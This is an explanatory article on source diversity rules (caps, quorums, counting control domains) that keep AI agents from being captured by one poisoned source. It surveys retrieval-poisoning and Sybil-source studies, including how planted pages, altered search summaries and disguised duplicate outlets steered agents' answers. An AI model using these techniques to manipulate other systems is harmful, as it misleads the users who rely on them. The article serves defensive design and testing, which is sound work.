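# Source diversity requirements: limiting how much of an AI agent's evidence can come from one origin

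## What a source diversity requirement is

A source diversity requirement is a rule that limits how much an AI agent may rely on evidence from any one origin. An agent here means an AI system built on a language model that gathers information and then answers, decides or acts. Some versions cap the evidence the agent takes from one origin, while others make it wait until several independent origins agree. Both are meant to keep whoever controls one influential source from determining what the agent treats as true when it answers or acts.

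A report is one document, passage or message that states a claim. Its origin is the party or process whose corruption or error would make the report false, which is not the same thing as a web address. A newspaper group that writes a story once and runs it on forty websites has produced forty reports from one origin. (Security engineers speak of a control domain: everything that one compromise lets an attacker alter.)

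### How an agent comes to believe something

A language model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training, so agents look things up. They usually do this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes as two phases. In the retrieval phase, the system fetches the passages most relevant to a question from a web search or a document store. In the generation phase, it puts those passages and the question into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into smaller steps: indexing, query planning, retrieval, re-ranking, assembling the model's input, and generation. If the system keeps only the ten highest-ranked pages, a page ranked eleventh has no influence on the answer.

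An agent repeats this loop many times. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain that the model itself decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, and that each result goes into a working memory that shapes the next query. A false passage that the agent reads early can therefore affect its later searches. Some agents also save what they have learned to a long-term memory and retrieve it in later sessions, and some systems continue training on the text they collect. In both cases, a false claim can remain in the system after the agent has finished the question it was researching.

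An agent can run dozens of searches without finding dozens of independent sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on agents that split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. Across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, the agents repeatedly retrieved the same Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries and forum posts. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

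### Poisoning and the three routes to capture

Poisoning means planting false or manipulative material where a system will take it in. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced the attack for retrieval. With five texts planted per target question in a database of millions of texts, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Planted text can also contain instructions to the model instead of false facts, an attack known as prompt injection.

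Poisoning can lead to single-source capture, a state in which one origin can by itself determine what the agent believes on a question. Capture can also happen without an attacker, for example when a news agency makes an honest mistake. It can come about in three ways, which call for different defences.

One route is persuasion, where a single report is enough to convince the agent. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote a page on his little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, and Google's answer later changed to say that no such journalists are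 known. The page did not need to be well argued because nobody else had written on the subject. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the title with a page of her own and failed. Germain guesses that this was because several other pages, including his BBC article exposing the hoax, were repeating his version by then.

One origin can also supply many reports by repeating itself under its own name. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested whether repetition could outweigh credibility by setting a government registry against a social-media account whose statement appeared twice. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced their bias towards the repeated source but did not remove it.

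The remaining route is disguise, in which one origin poses as several. Each apparent source it runs this way is called a Sybil source, after a type of attack in which one participant in a network creates many identities. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, repeats a warning from the monitoring organisation NewsGuard about a Russian network named Pravda, which floods the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models will pick them up. One origin can also appear as several without any intent to deceive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles, mostly because of agency stories, shared ownership and syndication.

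Reports that seem independent can share an origin even when their wording differs. A copy repeats an earlier report nearly word for word, while a rewrite gives the same content in new words. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other version, all three have based different, detailed arguments on the same credit-rating report. Both versions produce three votes, but in the second those votes rest on only one source.

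Metales and colleagues also ran an experiment that happens to pull the three routes apart. They gave four language models 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could know better, and varied the reports that came with each claim. Without any report the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted these shares:

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets |
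|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

Persuasion alone is enough to sway Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the other routes add almost nothing. Repetition works on phi4 but has no effect on Llama 3.2 unless the outlet names differ. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the differences is statistically significant. These are small or older models, and the percentages will not carry over to current ones. The more useful finding is that the effective route varies by model, so a designer who tests an agent against one route learns little about the others.

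It is less clear how often capture happens in ordinary use. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a monitoring organisation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of 128 answers. In a larger audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro found that leading chatbots repeated Kremlin claims much less than earlier work had suggested, and that when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier figures to small sets of questions.

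Both results could well be right, because GDI looked for gaps in coverage and Greene and Shapiro did not limit themselves to such gaps. Capture seems easiest on topics that only the attacker is writing about. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a planting experiment that fits this reading. Four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, while the other planted topics mostly failed.

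### Three forms of the rule

A per-origin cap limits the number or share of reports the agent may take from one origin. The idea comes from web search, where engineers diversify results so that one site does not fill the page. Before Google introduced such a limit, one site could hold four or five of the top ten results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results*, searchers now usually see at most two results from the same site, though Google allows more when it judges a site especially relevant.

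A quorum is the number of distinct origins that must support a claim before the agent accepts it. Journalists have long used a two-source rule, and designers of fault-tolerant computers assume that some machines may fail or give false results and let the others outvote them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies a quorum of two when it grades search agents. An agent fails if it retrieves many documents but bases its answer on only one, and a separate step then judges whether the sources are independent. When a claim misses the quorum, the agent abstains, which means it refuses to answer or act and often passes the case to a human.

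The third form groups reports that share an origin and shows the model one report from each group. This amounts to a cap of one report per origin, but in practice the system looks for shared origins across different websites, much as journalists count all reprints of an agency story as one source. Metales and colleagues built a version that keeps one report from each chain of detected copies. In a test with 15,084 real news articles and inserted false claims, it cut the share of copied lies that the model phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%. Ensembles of models have the same underlying problem, since an extra vote helps little when it repeats the errors of other votes.

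An invented case shows how the forms work. A haulage firm's agent has to find out whether Tarn Bridge will be open to lorries on Monday. Its search returns ten passages. Six come from the *Valley Herald*'s website and say the bridge will be closed. A seventh comes from *Tarn Today*, which has the same owner and rewords the *Herald*'s story. The other three, from the highways authority, a bus company and a regional newspaper, correctly say the bridge will be open. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent sides with the majority of the passages it reads, and that under a quorum it accepts a claim only if the opposite claim does not meet the quorum.

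| Rule | If each website is an origin | If each owner is an origin |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 closed, 3 open: "closed" | 7 closed, 3 open: "closed" |
| Cap of two per origin | 3 closed, 3 open: tie | 2 closed, 3 open: "open" |
| Quorum of two origins | Both claims reach it: abstain | Only "open" reaches it: "open" |
| One representative per origin | 2 closed, 3 open: "open" | 1 closed, 3 open: "open" |

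The six *Herald* passages are plain repetition, and every form of the rule removes most of their weight. The seventh passage is a mild case of disguise, but it is enough to spoil two of the three results in the middle column. If the owner spread all seven passages over seven websites with different names, and the agent counted websites, the cap would let all seven through, seven apparent origins would satisfy the quorum, and seven representatives would remain. Protection against disguise therefore depends on what the system counts as one source. The count on the honest side may also be too high, because if the bus company took its information from the highways authority, "open" has two origins, not three.

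To illustrate persuasion, suppose instead that only one of the ten passages mentions Monday, and that it is false. A cap removes nothing, and keeping one representative per origin leaves the passage in place, so the agent believes it. Only the quorum prevents this, by making the agent abstain. The quorum also helps when there are passages from honest sources, because a language model does not really take a majority vote and may follow the most confident text it is given. In that case, though, something outside the model has to do the counting.

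None of the three forms guards against collusion. If separate parties agree to make the same false claim without copying one another, they are separate origins, so they meet the requirement.

### The two errors

A designer who sets such a rule trades off two errors. The agent may believe a captured source, or it may reject a true claim that only one source supports. The second error would occur with the same ten passages about the bridge if the *Herald*'s reporter had obtained a closure order that the authority had not yet published, and the other three passages were out of date. An agent without any rule would then get the right answer, but every form of the rule in the right-hand column would lead it to send a lorry to a closed bridge.

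The size of this error depends heavily on the subject. In their test on real articles, Metales and colleagues found that allowing one report per copy chain lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2. A quorum can exclude far more true claims. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) counted the origins behind 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists. After they merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body, about three-quarters of the entries rested on a single origin. An agent with a quorum of two would reject those entries, even though a sanction imposed by only one government is still real.

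Abstention makes an error less harmful, since a refusal that reaches a human causes a delay rather than a wrong decision. But an attacker may also exploit it. Pandey and colleagues allow for an adversary who wants only to make the agent refuse, and one corrupted source is enough for that if the rule demands unanimity. A firm whose agent pays invoices may accept such stoppages because a fraudulent payment is hard to reverse, but the same rule would be absurd for an agent that recommends restaurants.

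Meeting a quorum also does not make a claim true, because two independent sources can both be wrong. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents use evidence, therefore treats independence as one requirement among several. It does not allow an agent to assert a claim based on independent sources that are unverified.

No choice of numbers removes the conflict between the two errors. Pandey and colleagues prove that if even one origin may be corrupt, no rule can safely accept a value that only one origin supplies, because a lone honest source and a lone corrupt one can produce the same evidence. To handle this, they use a trusted anchor, a source that the agent accepts alone for a named kind of fact because it is protected and checked by other means. For the account number on an invoice, they use the bank's own check that the account matches the name, together with the firm's pre-existing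 list of approved payees.

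## Measuring how far one source can move an agent

To judge whether a source diversity rule is worth its drawbacks, a designer first has to know how exposed the agent is without one. Exposure depends on how often a source's material reaches the agent and how often it then changes the answer. If a page reaches the agent in 60% of runs and changes the answer in half of those, it changes the answer in 30% of all runs. It helps to measure the two rates separately, because a rule can improve one without changing the other.

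### How often one source reaches the agent

Zhang and colleagues measured both figures on three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on the small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. They first logged every page the agents retrieved for their 176 questions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages came from sites where anyone can post, most often Reddit. STORM retrieved 163 of these pages for at least two questions in the same topic group. Of those 163, 48 came up for questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription and only one for questions about weight-loss supplements.

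For each agent and topic, they then took the public page that came up most often and added about 13 words to its search-result summary to recommend an invented product or business. They altered the summary on its way to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the web.

| Agent | Altered page reached the agent | Report named the invention, if the page reached the agent | Report named the invention, all runs |
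|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The added words typically made up about 3% of the text that OmniThink received and less than 1% of what the other two received. Longer pages did not weaken the effect much. When the passage was planted at the end of a whole Reddit thread, between 30% and 53% of the reports still named the invention, counting only reports where the agent had received an altered thread.

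Altering every page from one forum, instead of a single page, raised the overall rate from 31% to 41% for Co-STORM and from 37% to 51% for STORM. It made little difference for OmniThink. A cap of one page per forum would undo only part of that increase, because the page it let through would still be altered.

A further test shows why the two figures should be kept separate. On 460 questions adapted from online communities about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a non-existent supplement in 46% of the runs that an altered page reached, about the same rate as before. But the page reached only 22% of runs, so the overall rate was 10%. Commercial agents also differ in how often they cite public posting sites. These sites supplied 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, though Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on either.

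How much an origin publishes is a poor guide to its reach. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten consumer AI search tools. The 20 most-cited domains received 21% of the citations on the least concentrated tool and 71% on the most concentrated. In a live experiment on topics with little competition, one article on a site that a tool already favoured had more effect on citations than over 20 matched posts elsewhere. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. A designer therefore has to log what the agent retrieves rather than infer it from how much each publisher puts out.

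### How much one report weighs

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) looked at the other figure, the effect of a report the model has already read. They gave six language models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the most relevant trials, one source disagreed with the other three, and Pradhan and Goley varied how that source supported its estimate.

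In one example, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at around 82%. The analyst reported a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossible with the 2,400 customers given as the study's sample size. A sample that size would produce an interval about four percentage points wide.

They measured the analyst's pull with an index:

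index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model stays with the other sources, and an index of 1 means it adopts the dissenter's figure. A plain average of all four sources would give 0.25. With the numbers above, an index of 0.67 corresponds to an estimate of about 60%.

When the dissenter described a plausible method and added impossible statistics, the index was 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.65 for OLMo 3.1 Think and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these three models, the dissenter outweighed the other three sources combined. The index was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.39 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both still above an equal share. Only Qwen 32B, at 0.24, gave the dissenter no extra weight. Valid statistics in the same place raised the index by at most 0.10.

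The models were often able to detect the flaw that misled them. In the customer-retention example, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when it saw the claim alone and had instructions to review the statistics. In a marketing example with a subtler flaw, no model found the problem in more than 23% of reviews, so the failure there was partly an inability to detect the flaw. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, gave the dissenter almost no influence.

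Pradhan and Goley also tried to fix the problem with instructions. A general request to evaluate sources critically did not help. A checklist naming the exact flaws made some models more suspicious, but they conclude that it produced blanket scepticism. Their results seem somewhat better than that for two models, whose index fell more for impossible statistics than for valid ones. The checklist lowered Opus 4.5's index by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04. However, whoever writes such a checklist has to know in advance what the fabrication will look like.

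For a source diversity requirement, the important detail is that the dissenter spoke only once. As with the lone false passage about Tarn Bridge, a quorum would have kept the figure out and a cap would not. (Having the model read each source separately is another possible remedy.)

Precise detail can unsettle people too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026), who works at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes spending weeks on a Texas businessman who seemed to be struggling to fund a single oil refinery. He then found a website for another of the man's companies, which claimed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of storage across six global hubs. The website was fictional, and the company's listed phone numbers included those of a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Elliott blames a feedback loop between the site and Google's unreliable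 answers. He could check the website against lawsuits, property records and company filings, which an agent running its first search would not have.

Newer models vary widely in how easily planted pages influence them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program replaced the top search results with planted pages that recommended a particular brand, so the test assumed that an attacker could get pages into those results. A single page imitating an authoritative institution succeeded in 14% of cases on average. Three planted pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded in 25%, and three that cited one another succeeded in 37%. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while against Gemini 3 Flash they succeeded in 27%, 73% and 66% of cases respectively.

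Chen and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of apparently distinct sources rose, but not when the same source repeated itself. In the copying experiment described earlier, repetition alone could sway phi4, an older model. If the newer pattern holds for a designer's own agent, a cap that counts website names would mostly block repetition by a single source, which was already failing.

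### When one party chooses the documents

Someone can also move an agent without writing anything, by choosing what it reads. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested this with artificial posts about remote work. Each agent read 45 posts, 10 of them neutral and 35 leaning the same way, towards either the office or remote work. It then made six decisions for a company, such as where to hire and how to judge performance. Usman scored each decision 0 for the office option, 1 for a hybrid and 2 for the remote option, and compared the average scores after the two kinds of feed.

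Some freely downloadable models moved a long way. Granite 4's choice of general work policy shifted by a full point, from one option to the next. Others barely moved, and how far a model moved could also vary from one decision to another. A short test with only five posts on each side predicted these differences well. Across three model families that Usman had held back for the purpose, it flagged nine of the 13 combinations of model and decision that the longer feed moved noticeably, missed the other four, and raised no false alarms. The test is a quick way to find weak spots, though it won't catch all of them.

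The result was different for three versions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running on GPT-5.6 models. None of their 18 shifts after 45 posts was statistically significant once Usman corrected for the number of tests. This is encouraging but far from showing that deployed agents are immune, because each condition had only 20 runs, the agents could not search for themselves, and all the posts concerned one subject. The largest shift, on how to judge performance, was 0.40 points, which is not negligible. On that decision, one version moved by 0.70 points after only five posts, so agents may be easier to move when they have read less.

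Usman also warned seven downloadable models that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one side. On average, the warning made almost no difference. A source diversity requirement might not help either, because each post in a one-sided feed can have a different, honest author, and a cap or quorum based on authors would then accept the whole feed. The designer would also have to vary who selects the evidence, for example by using search services run by different companies.

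### Scoring the answers

Most attack studies report the share of answers in which the attacker got the intended result. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, argue that this hides much of the damage, and sort every answer into one of four outcomes instead. Suppose an attacker wants the haulage firm's agent to believe that Tarn Bridge is closed when it is open:

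- **Correct:** the agent answers that the bridge is open.
- **Hijacked:** it answers that the bridge is closed, as the attacker intended.
- **Abstained:** it declines to answer.
- **Drifted:** it gives some third answer, such as that the bridge is open only to cars.

"Polymorphic" in the title means that the Sybil sources use different wording, which gets them past filters that look for matching words. For each of 2,982 questions, Lee and Kim had a language model write six such passages in support of the same wrong answer. To remove the effect of retrieval, they gave five models a fixed set of ten passages: the six planted ones, two that supported the right answer and two others.

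| Model | Correct before attack | Correct | Hijacked | Abstained | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 19% | 21% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 15% | 17% | 49% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 18% | 21% | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 14% | 22% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 12% | 16% | 48% | 23% |

These are older models, and strict answer matching keeps the scores low even without an attack, but comparing the outcomes is still useful. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B had similar attack success rates, but Qwen2.5-72B abstained far more often, while GPT-OSS-120B tended to give a wrong answer other than the attacker's (drift). The difference matters a lot for a firm that sends unanswered questions to a human, though part of it arises because the test cut off some of GPT-OSS-120B's long responses and counted them as drift.

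The hijack rate alone can understate the harm. On 500 of the questions, six near-identical copies hijacked only 4% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers, while six rewrites hijacked 23%. But accuracy was slightly lower with the copies (16%) than with the rewrites (19%), because most of the harm from the copies took the form of abstention and drift.

Even the four totals can mislead without a comparison of each question before and during the attack. Qwen2.5-72B drifted on 32% of questions before the attack and 24% during it, which could suggest that the attack made it more careful. Lee and Kim therefore tracked the questions the model had answered correctly before the attack. During the attack, it still answered 30% of those correctly, while 26% were hijacked, 31% ended in abstention and 12% drifted.

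Something like drift also appeared on the live web in June 2026. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported that the search engine's AI answer falsely claimed President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Members of a Reddit community that tries to feed false information to AI models had been spreading the story of Vance's death. Dellinger attributes the answer partly to this campaign and partly to the AI inventing connections between sources. If the campaign planted only the Vance story, a test that looked for that story alone would have missed the false claim about Trump.

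A model can also have a low attack success rate because it distrusts legitimate sources too. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues asked models about software add-ons for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, rejected a legitimate platform in eight of ten cases where there was no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

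### An exposure test

These findings suggest a test that a designer can run before and after adding a rule. The test should cover the whole agent, including its search tools and instructions, because the software around a model can change the result. Chen and colleagues found that one standard agent framework made two models harder to fool but made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to pages that imitated an authority.

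The test questions should come from the agent's real work and have answers that a person has verified. Some should concern topics that few sources cover, since capture seems easiest there. The designer should first ask the model each question without search results, to find out which ones it can already answer. It also helps to set aside some questions until the rule is final, so that nobody tunes the rule to them.

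The designer saves the search results for each question and inserts the planted reports into the saved copy. This keeps false material off the public web and lets the designer test the source diversity rule on the same evidence later.

| Condition | What the agent reads | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary results | The starting point |
| One false report | Ordinary results and one convincing false report | Persuasion |
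| Repetition | Several false reports under one name | The extra effect of volume |
| Disguise | The same false reports under several names | The extra effect of apparent independence |
| Lone truth | A true claim that only one origin supports | True claims that the agent rejects |

The repetition and disguise conditions should use identical texts, so that only the names differ. Each condition with false reports needs two versions. In the first, the reports always reach the agent, which isolates their effect on the answer. In the second, they compete with ordinary pages for a place in the search results, which tests whether they reach the agent at all. The clean condition also needs two runs, because agents vary their searches and some answers will change by chance.

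**Measures.** For every run, the designer records whether a planted report reached the agent and which of the four outcomes followed, then compares the outcome with the clean answer to the same question. For numerical questions, Pradhan and Goley's index shows partial movement that a simple count of successes would miss. If the agent also takes actions, the record should include them. A person should check a sample of the scores. In a recheck of 250 clean answers that the automatic scoring in Lee and Kim's benchmark had marked as drift, one author found that about 15% contained the correct answer.

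**Sample size.** A few dozen questions can reveal a serious weakness but cannot establish safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted each type of attack on all 44 of Chen and colleagues' questions, but its true failure rate for each type could still be as high as about 6.6%, at 95% confidence. Measuring a hijack rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 questions. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 200 questions in each run, usually fewer if both runs use the same questions. Repeating one question many times is not a substitute for using more questions.

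The clean and lone-truth conditions may need the most questions, because the harm a rule does there can be small and still matter. With 200 questions, a designer could easily miss a drop of two or three percentage points in correct answers. For an agent that handles thousands of questions a day, that drop could mean dozens of extra errors or refusals.

When the designer repeats the test with the rule in place, the test also needs planted reports designed to satisfy the rule, because an attacker who knows that the rule counts websites will use several.

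## Deciding what counts as one source

A designer can count sources by passage, page, web domain, owner, upstream origin (whoever first supplied the information) or control domain. These units can give very different totals for the same evidence.

We can add some details to the earlier example of ten passages about Tarn Bridge. The seven "closed" passages come from five pages, because the search tool cut long *Herald* articles into pieces. The bus company got its information from the highways authority's website. One web contractor holds the passwords to both the authority's and the regional newspaper's websites, so anyone who stole those passwords could falsify all three "open" reports.

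| Unit | "Closed" | "Open" | What the unit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 7 | 3 | One page can yield several passages |
| Page | 5 | 3 | One site can publish any number of pages |
| Web domain | 2 | 3 | One owner can run several sites |
| Owner | 1 | 3 | Separate owners can pass on the same information |
| Upstream origin | 1 | 2 | Someone else may be able to alter the reports |
| Control domain | 1 | 1 | Control that the designer does not know about |

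Only the control domain fully fits the definition of an origin, but it is also the hardest to identify, so working systems tend to use the units higher up. Pandey and colleagues point out that even the certified defence by Xiang and colleagues counts passages, so an attacker can exceed its limits by duplicating a text.

Moving down the table usually lowers the number of sources counted, but the web domain can already be too coarse. Reddit is one domain with millions of unconnected users, and a rule that counts domains counts them all as one source.

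### Journalism's two-source rule

The best-known version of the two-source rule comes from the Washington Post's Watergate coverage. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein recalled in *All the President's Men* (1974) that, under an unwritten rule that developed during their reporting, the paper would not print an allegation of probably criminal conduct unless two sources confirmed it. By 2005, according to Newswatch's *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005), many American newspapers required a second source for anything from an anonymous one, and some also made an editor speak to the source.

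Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters currently requires a second source for every statement by a named person. The Associated Press requires more than one source when the sourcing is anonymous, according to its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), and its 2006 statement had nearly the same wording. In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the agency adds that the sources must be independent. Reuters tells its journalists in *Standards & Values* that "two or more sources are better than one" and asks them to cross-check wherever possible.

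The BBC has applied the rule more broadly. *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, older BBC guidance that became evidence in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, set a basic rule of two independent sources for any story. The BBC's *Breaking News*, also in evidence, sometimes let the UK desk run a story from the Press Association alone, but told it to treat details such as a death toll with caution until it had checked them. An agent could make the same distinction, since one report may be enough to establish that an event happened but not how many people died.

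All three organisations allow a single source in some cases. Reuters requires special authorisation for a story from one anonymous source, the Associated Press makes rare exceptions for authoritative figures who give very detailed information, and the BBC trusted its own correspondents.

Reprints of a news agency story count as one source because a newspaper that simply reprints the story adds no check of its own, so it repeats any error the agency made. By contrast, Associated Press journalists who want to use another outlet's material from anonymous sources must try to get the information on the record or, at a minimum, confirm it through their own reporting. If they use it, they must credit the outlet that obtained it.

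Two reports that seem independent can also come from the same person. The BBC guidance noted that an editor might know that a Reuters correspondent was also the BBC's trusted stringer, a freelance reporter. This could be a reason for the BBC to rely on the Reuters story, but it would also be a reason not to count that story and the stringer's own copy as two sources.

Newsrooms can catch some of these overlaps because they know who their sources are. At the Associated Press, a manager must know the identity of every anonymous source. An agent that sees "a senior official" cited in two newspapers cannot tell whether both reporters spoke to the same person. Without other evidence, it should not treat the two stories as independent.

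### One informant behind a hundred reports

The American case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi asylum seeker whom the Americans knew by the codename Curveball. He arrived in Munich in November 1999 and told the German foreign intelligence service about the plants (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which shared it with the CIA.

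Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him. It saw its job as passing them on and did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. The CIA never had direct access to him and worked from DIA translations of German texts, although he had spoken in English and Arabic. Three intelligence services had handled the story, but only one man claimed to have seen the plants.

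In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged, citing multiple sources, that Iraq had mobile production plants. Besides the main informant, they had three others, each of whom had supplied a single report. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts still used it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that other sources had corroborated the account of an unnamed Iraqi eyewitness.

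The account was false. A second informant recanted in October 2003, the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications in May 2004, and investigators in Iraq found no evidence of the plants. Prados notes that the presidential commission that examined the failure blamed it primarily on relying too heavily on Curveball.

Counting by origin would have reduced just over 100 reports to four informants, or three without the known fabricator. Senior officials would have seen how thin the evidence was, and that might have changed their judgment. (One CIA division chief later said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".) But the claim would still have met a quorum of two, because the remaining informants seemed to support it.

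Curveball's influence also spread in ways that a count of informants would miss. In May 2003 the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence of the weapons programme. Even this physical evidence depended partly on Curveball, who had helped to interpret the trailers by identifying components in photographs. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. His story also raised confidence about chemical weapons, because much of that confidence rested on the confidence about biological ones, according to an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

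### Counting what an attacker would have to corrupt

A report can have more than one weak point. Even if Curveball had told the truth, a mistranslation by a German official would have made the American reports wrong. Pandey and colleagues therefore assign each report a dependency set rather than a single origin. The set contains every control domain that could by itself remove or falsify the report.

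They illustrate this with sanctions. When a country designates a company on its own authority, the dependency set of that listing contains only the country. If the country copies a United Nations designation into its national list, the set contains the country and the UN, because corrupting either would erase the listing.

Suppose an agent must find out whether a shipping company is under sanctions before it pays an invoice. It finds the company on five lists:

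| Report | Dependency set |
|---|---|
| UN list | UN |
| Country A's list, copied from the UN | A, UN |
| Country B's list, copied from the UN | B, UN |
| Country C's list, copied from the UN | C, UN |
| Country D's list, from its own investigation | D |

The question is how few control domains an attacker would have to corrupt to affect all five reports. In symbols, with D(r) as the dependency set of report r and X as the set of domains the attacker corrupts:

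m = the smallest |X| such that X shares at least one member with every D(r)

Mathematicians call such an X a minimum hitting set because it "hits" every dependency set at least once. Pandey and colleagues call m the corruption-distinct count. In this example, corrupting the UN removes its own listing and the copies in A, B and C, but the attacker must also corrupt country D to remove D's listing. The count is therefore two, even though the agent found five lists from five authorities. Without country D, it would be one.

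A fact with a count of m keeps at least one honest report if the attacker controls at most m − 1 domains. Here the agent would still find the company on a list if any one domain were corrupted. But it should not take a majority vote among the lists, because corrupting the UN would change four of the five. Pandey and colleagues therefore also calculate the largest number of reports that an attacker with f domains can alter, which is four in this example for f = 1.

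The hitting set can also give a count that simple grouping would miss. Suppose three newspapers investigate a story in pairs and publish three articles, with dependency sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. A single corrupt newspaper can spoil only two of the articles, so the right count is two. If the agent instead grouped articles that share a newspaper, all three would count as one source.

Finding the smallest set can take impractically long when many reports overlap, but most real cases are small. Pandey and colleagues first select every domain that is the only way to hit some report, which would settle the sanctions example immediately. They then solve the rest exactly if it involves 22 domains or fewer, and use a faster approximation otherwise. The approximation can overstate the count and make the evidence look safer than it is, so they advise against relying on it in a deployed system.

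### One vote per control domain

Another way to count is to trace each document back to its original and give each original one vote, so that a hundred copies of an article count once. Pandey and colleagues show that a corrupt source can defeat this method by writing two different original documents that make the same false claim, since each has its own lineage. The *Valley Herald* could do this with separate articles about a closure order, a structural survey and a diversion route.

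They simulated the problem with one corrupt control domain (f = 1) that published one or two false originals along with copies. The system either accepted a value or abstained:

| Origins (N) | False originals | One vote per report | One vote per lineage | One vote per control domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Accepts false value | Abstains | Abstains |
| 2 | 2 | Accepts false value | Accepts false value | Abstains |
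| 3 | 1 | Abstains | Accepts true value | Accepts true value |
| 3 | 2 | Abstains | Abstains | Accepts true value |

Suppose there are three control domains, and the corrupt one publishes two false originals while the two honest ones publish one original each. Counting lineages gives each side two votes. Copy detection cannot fix this, because neither false original is a copy of the other. Counting control domains gives the corrupt one a single vote, however much it publishes.

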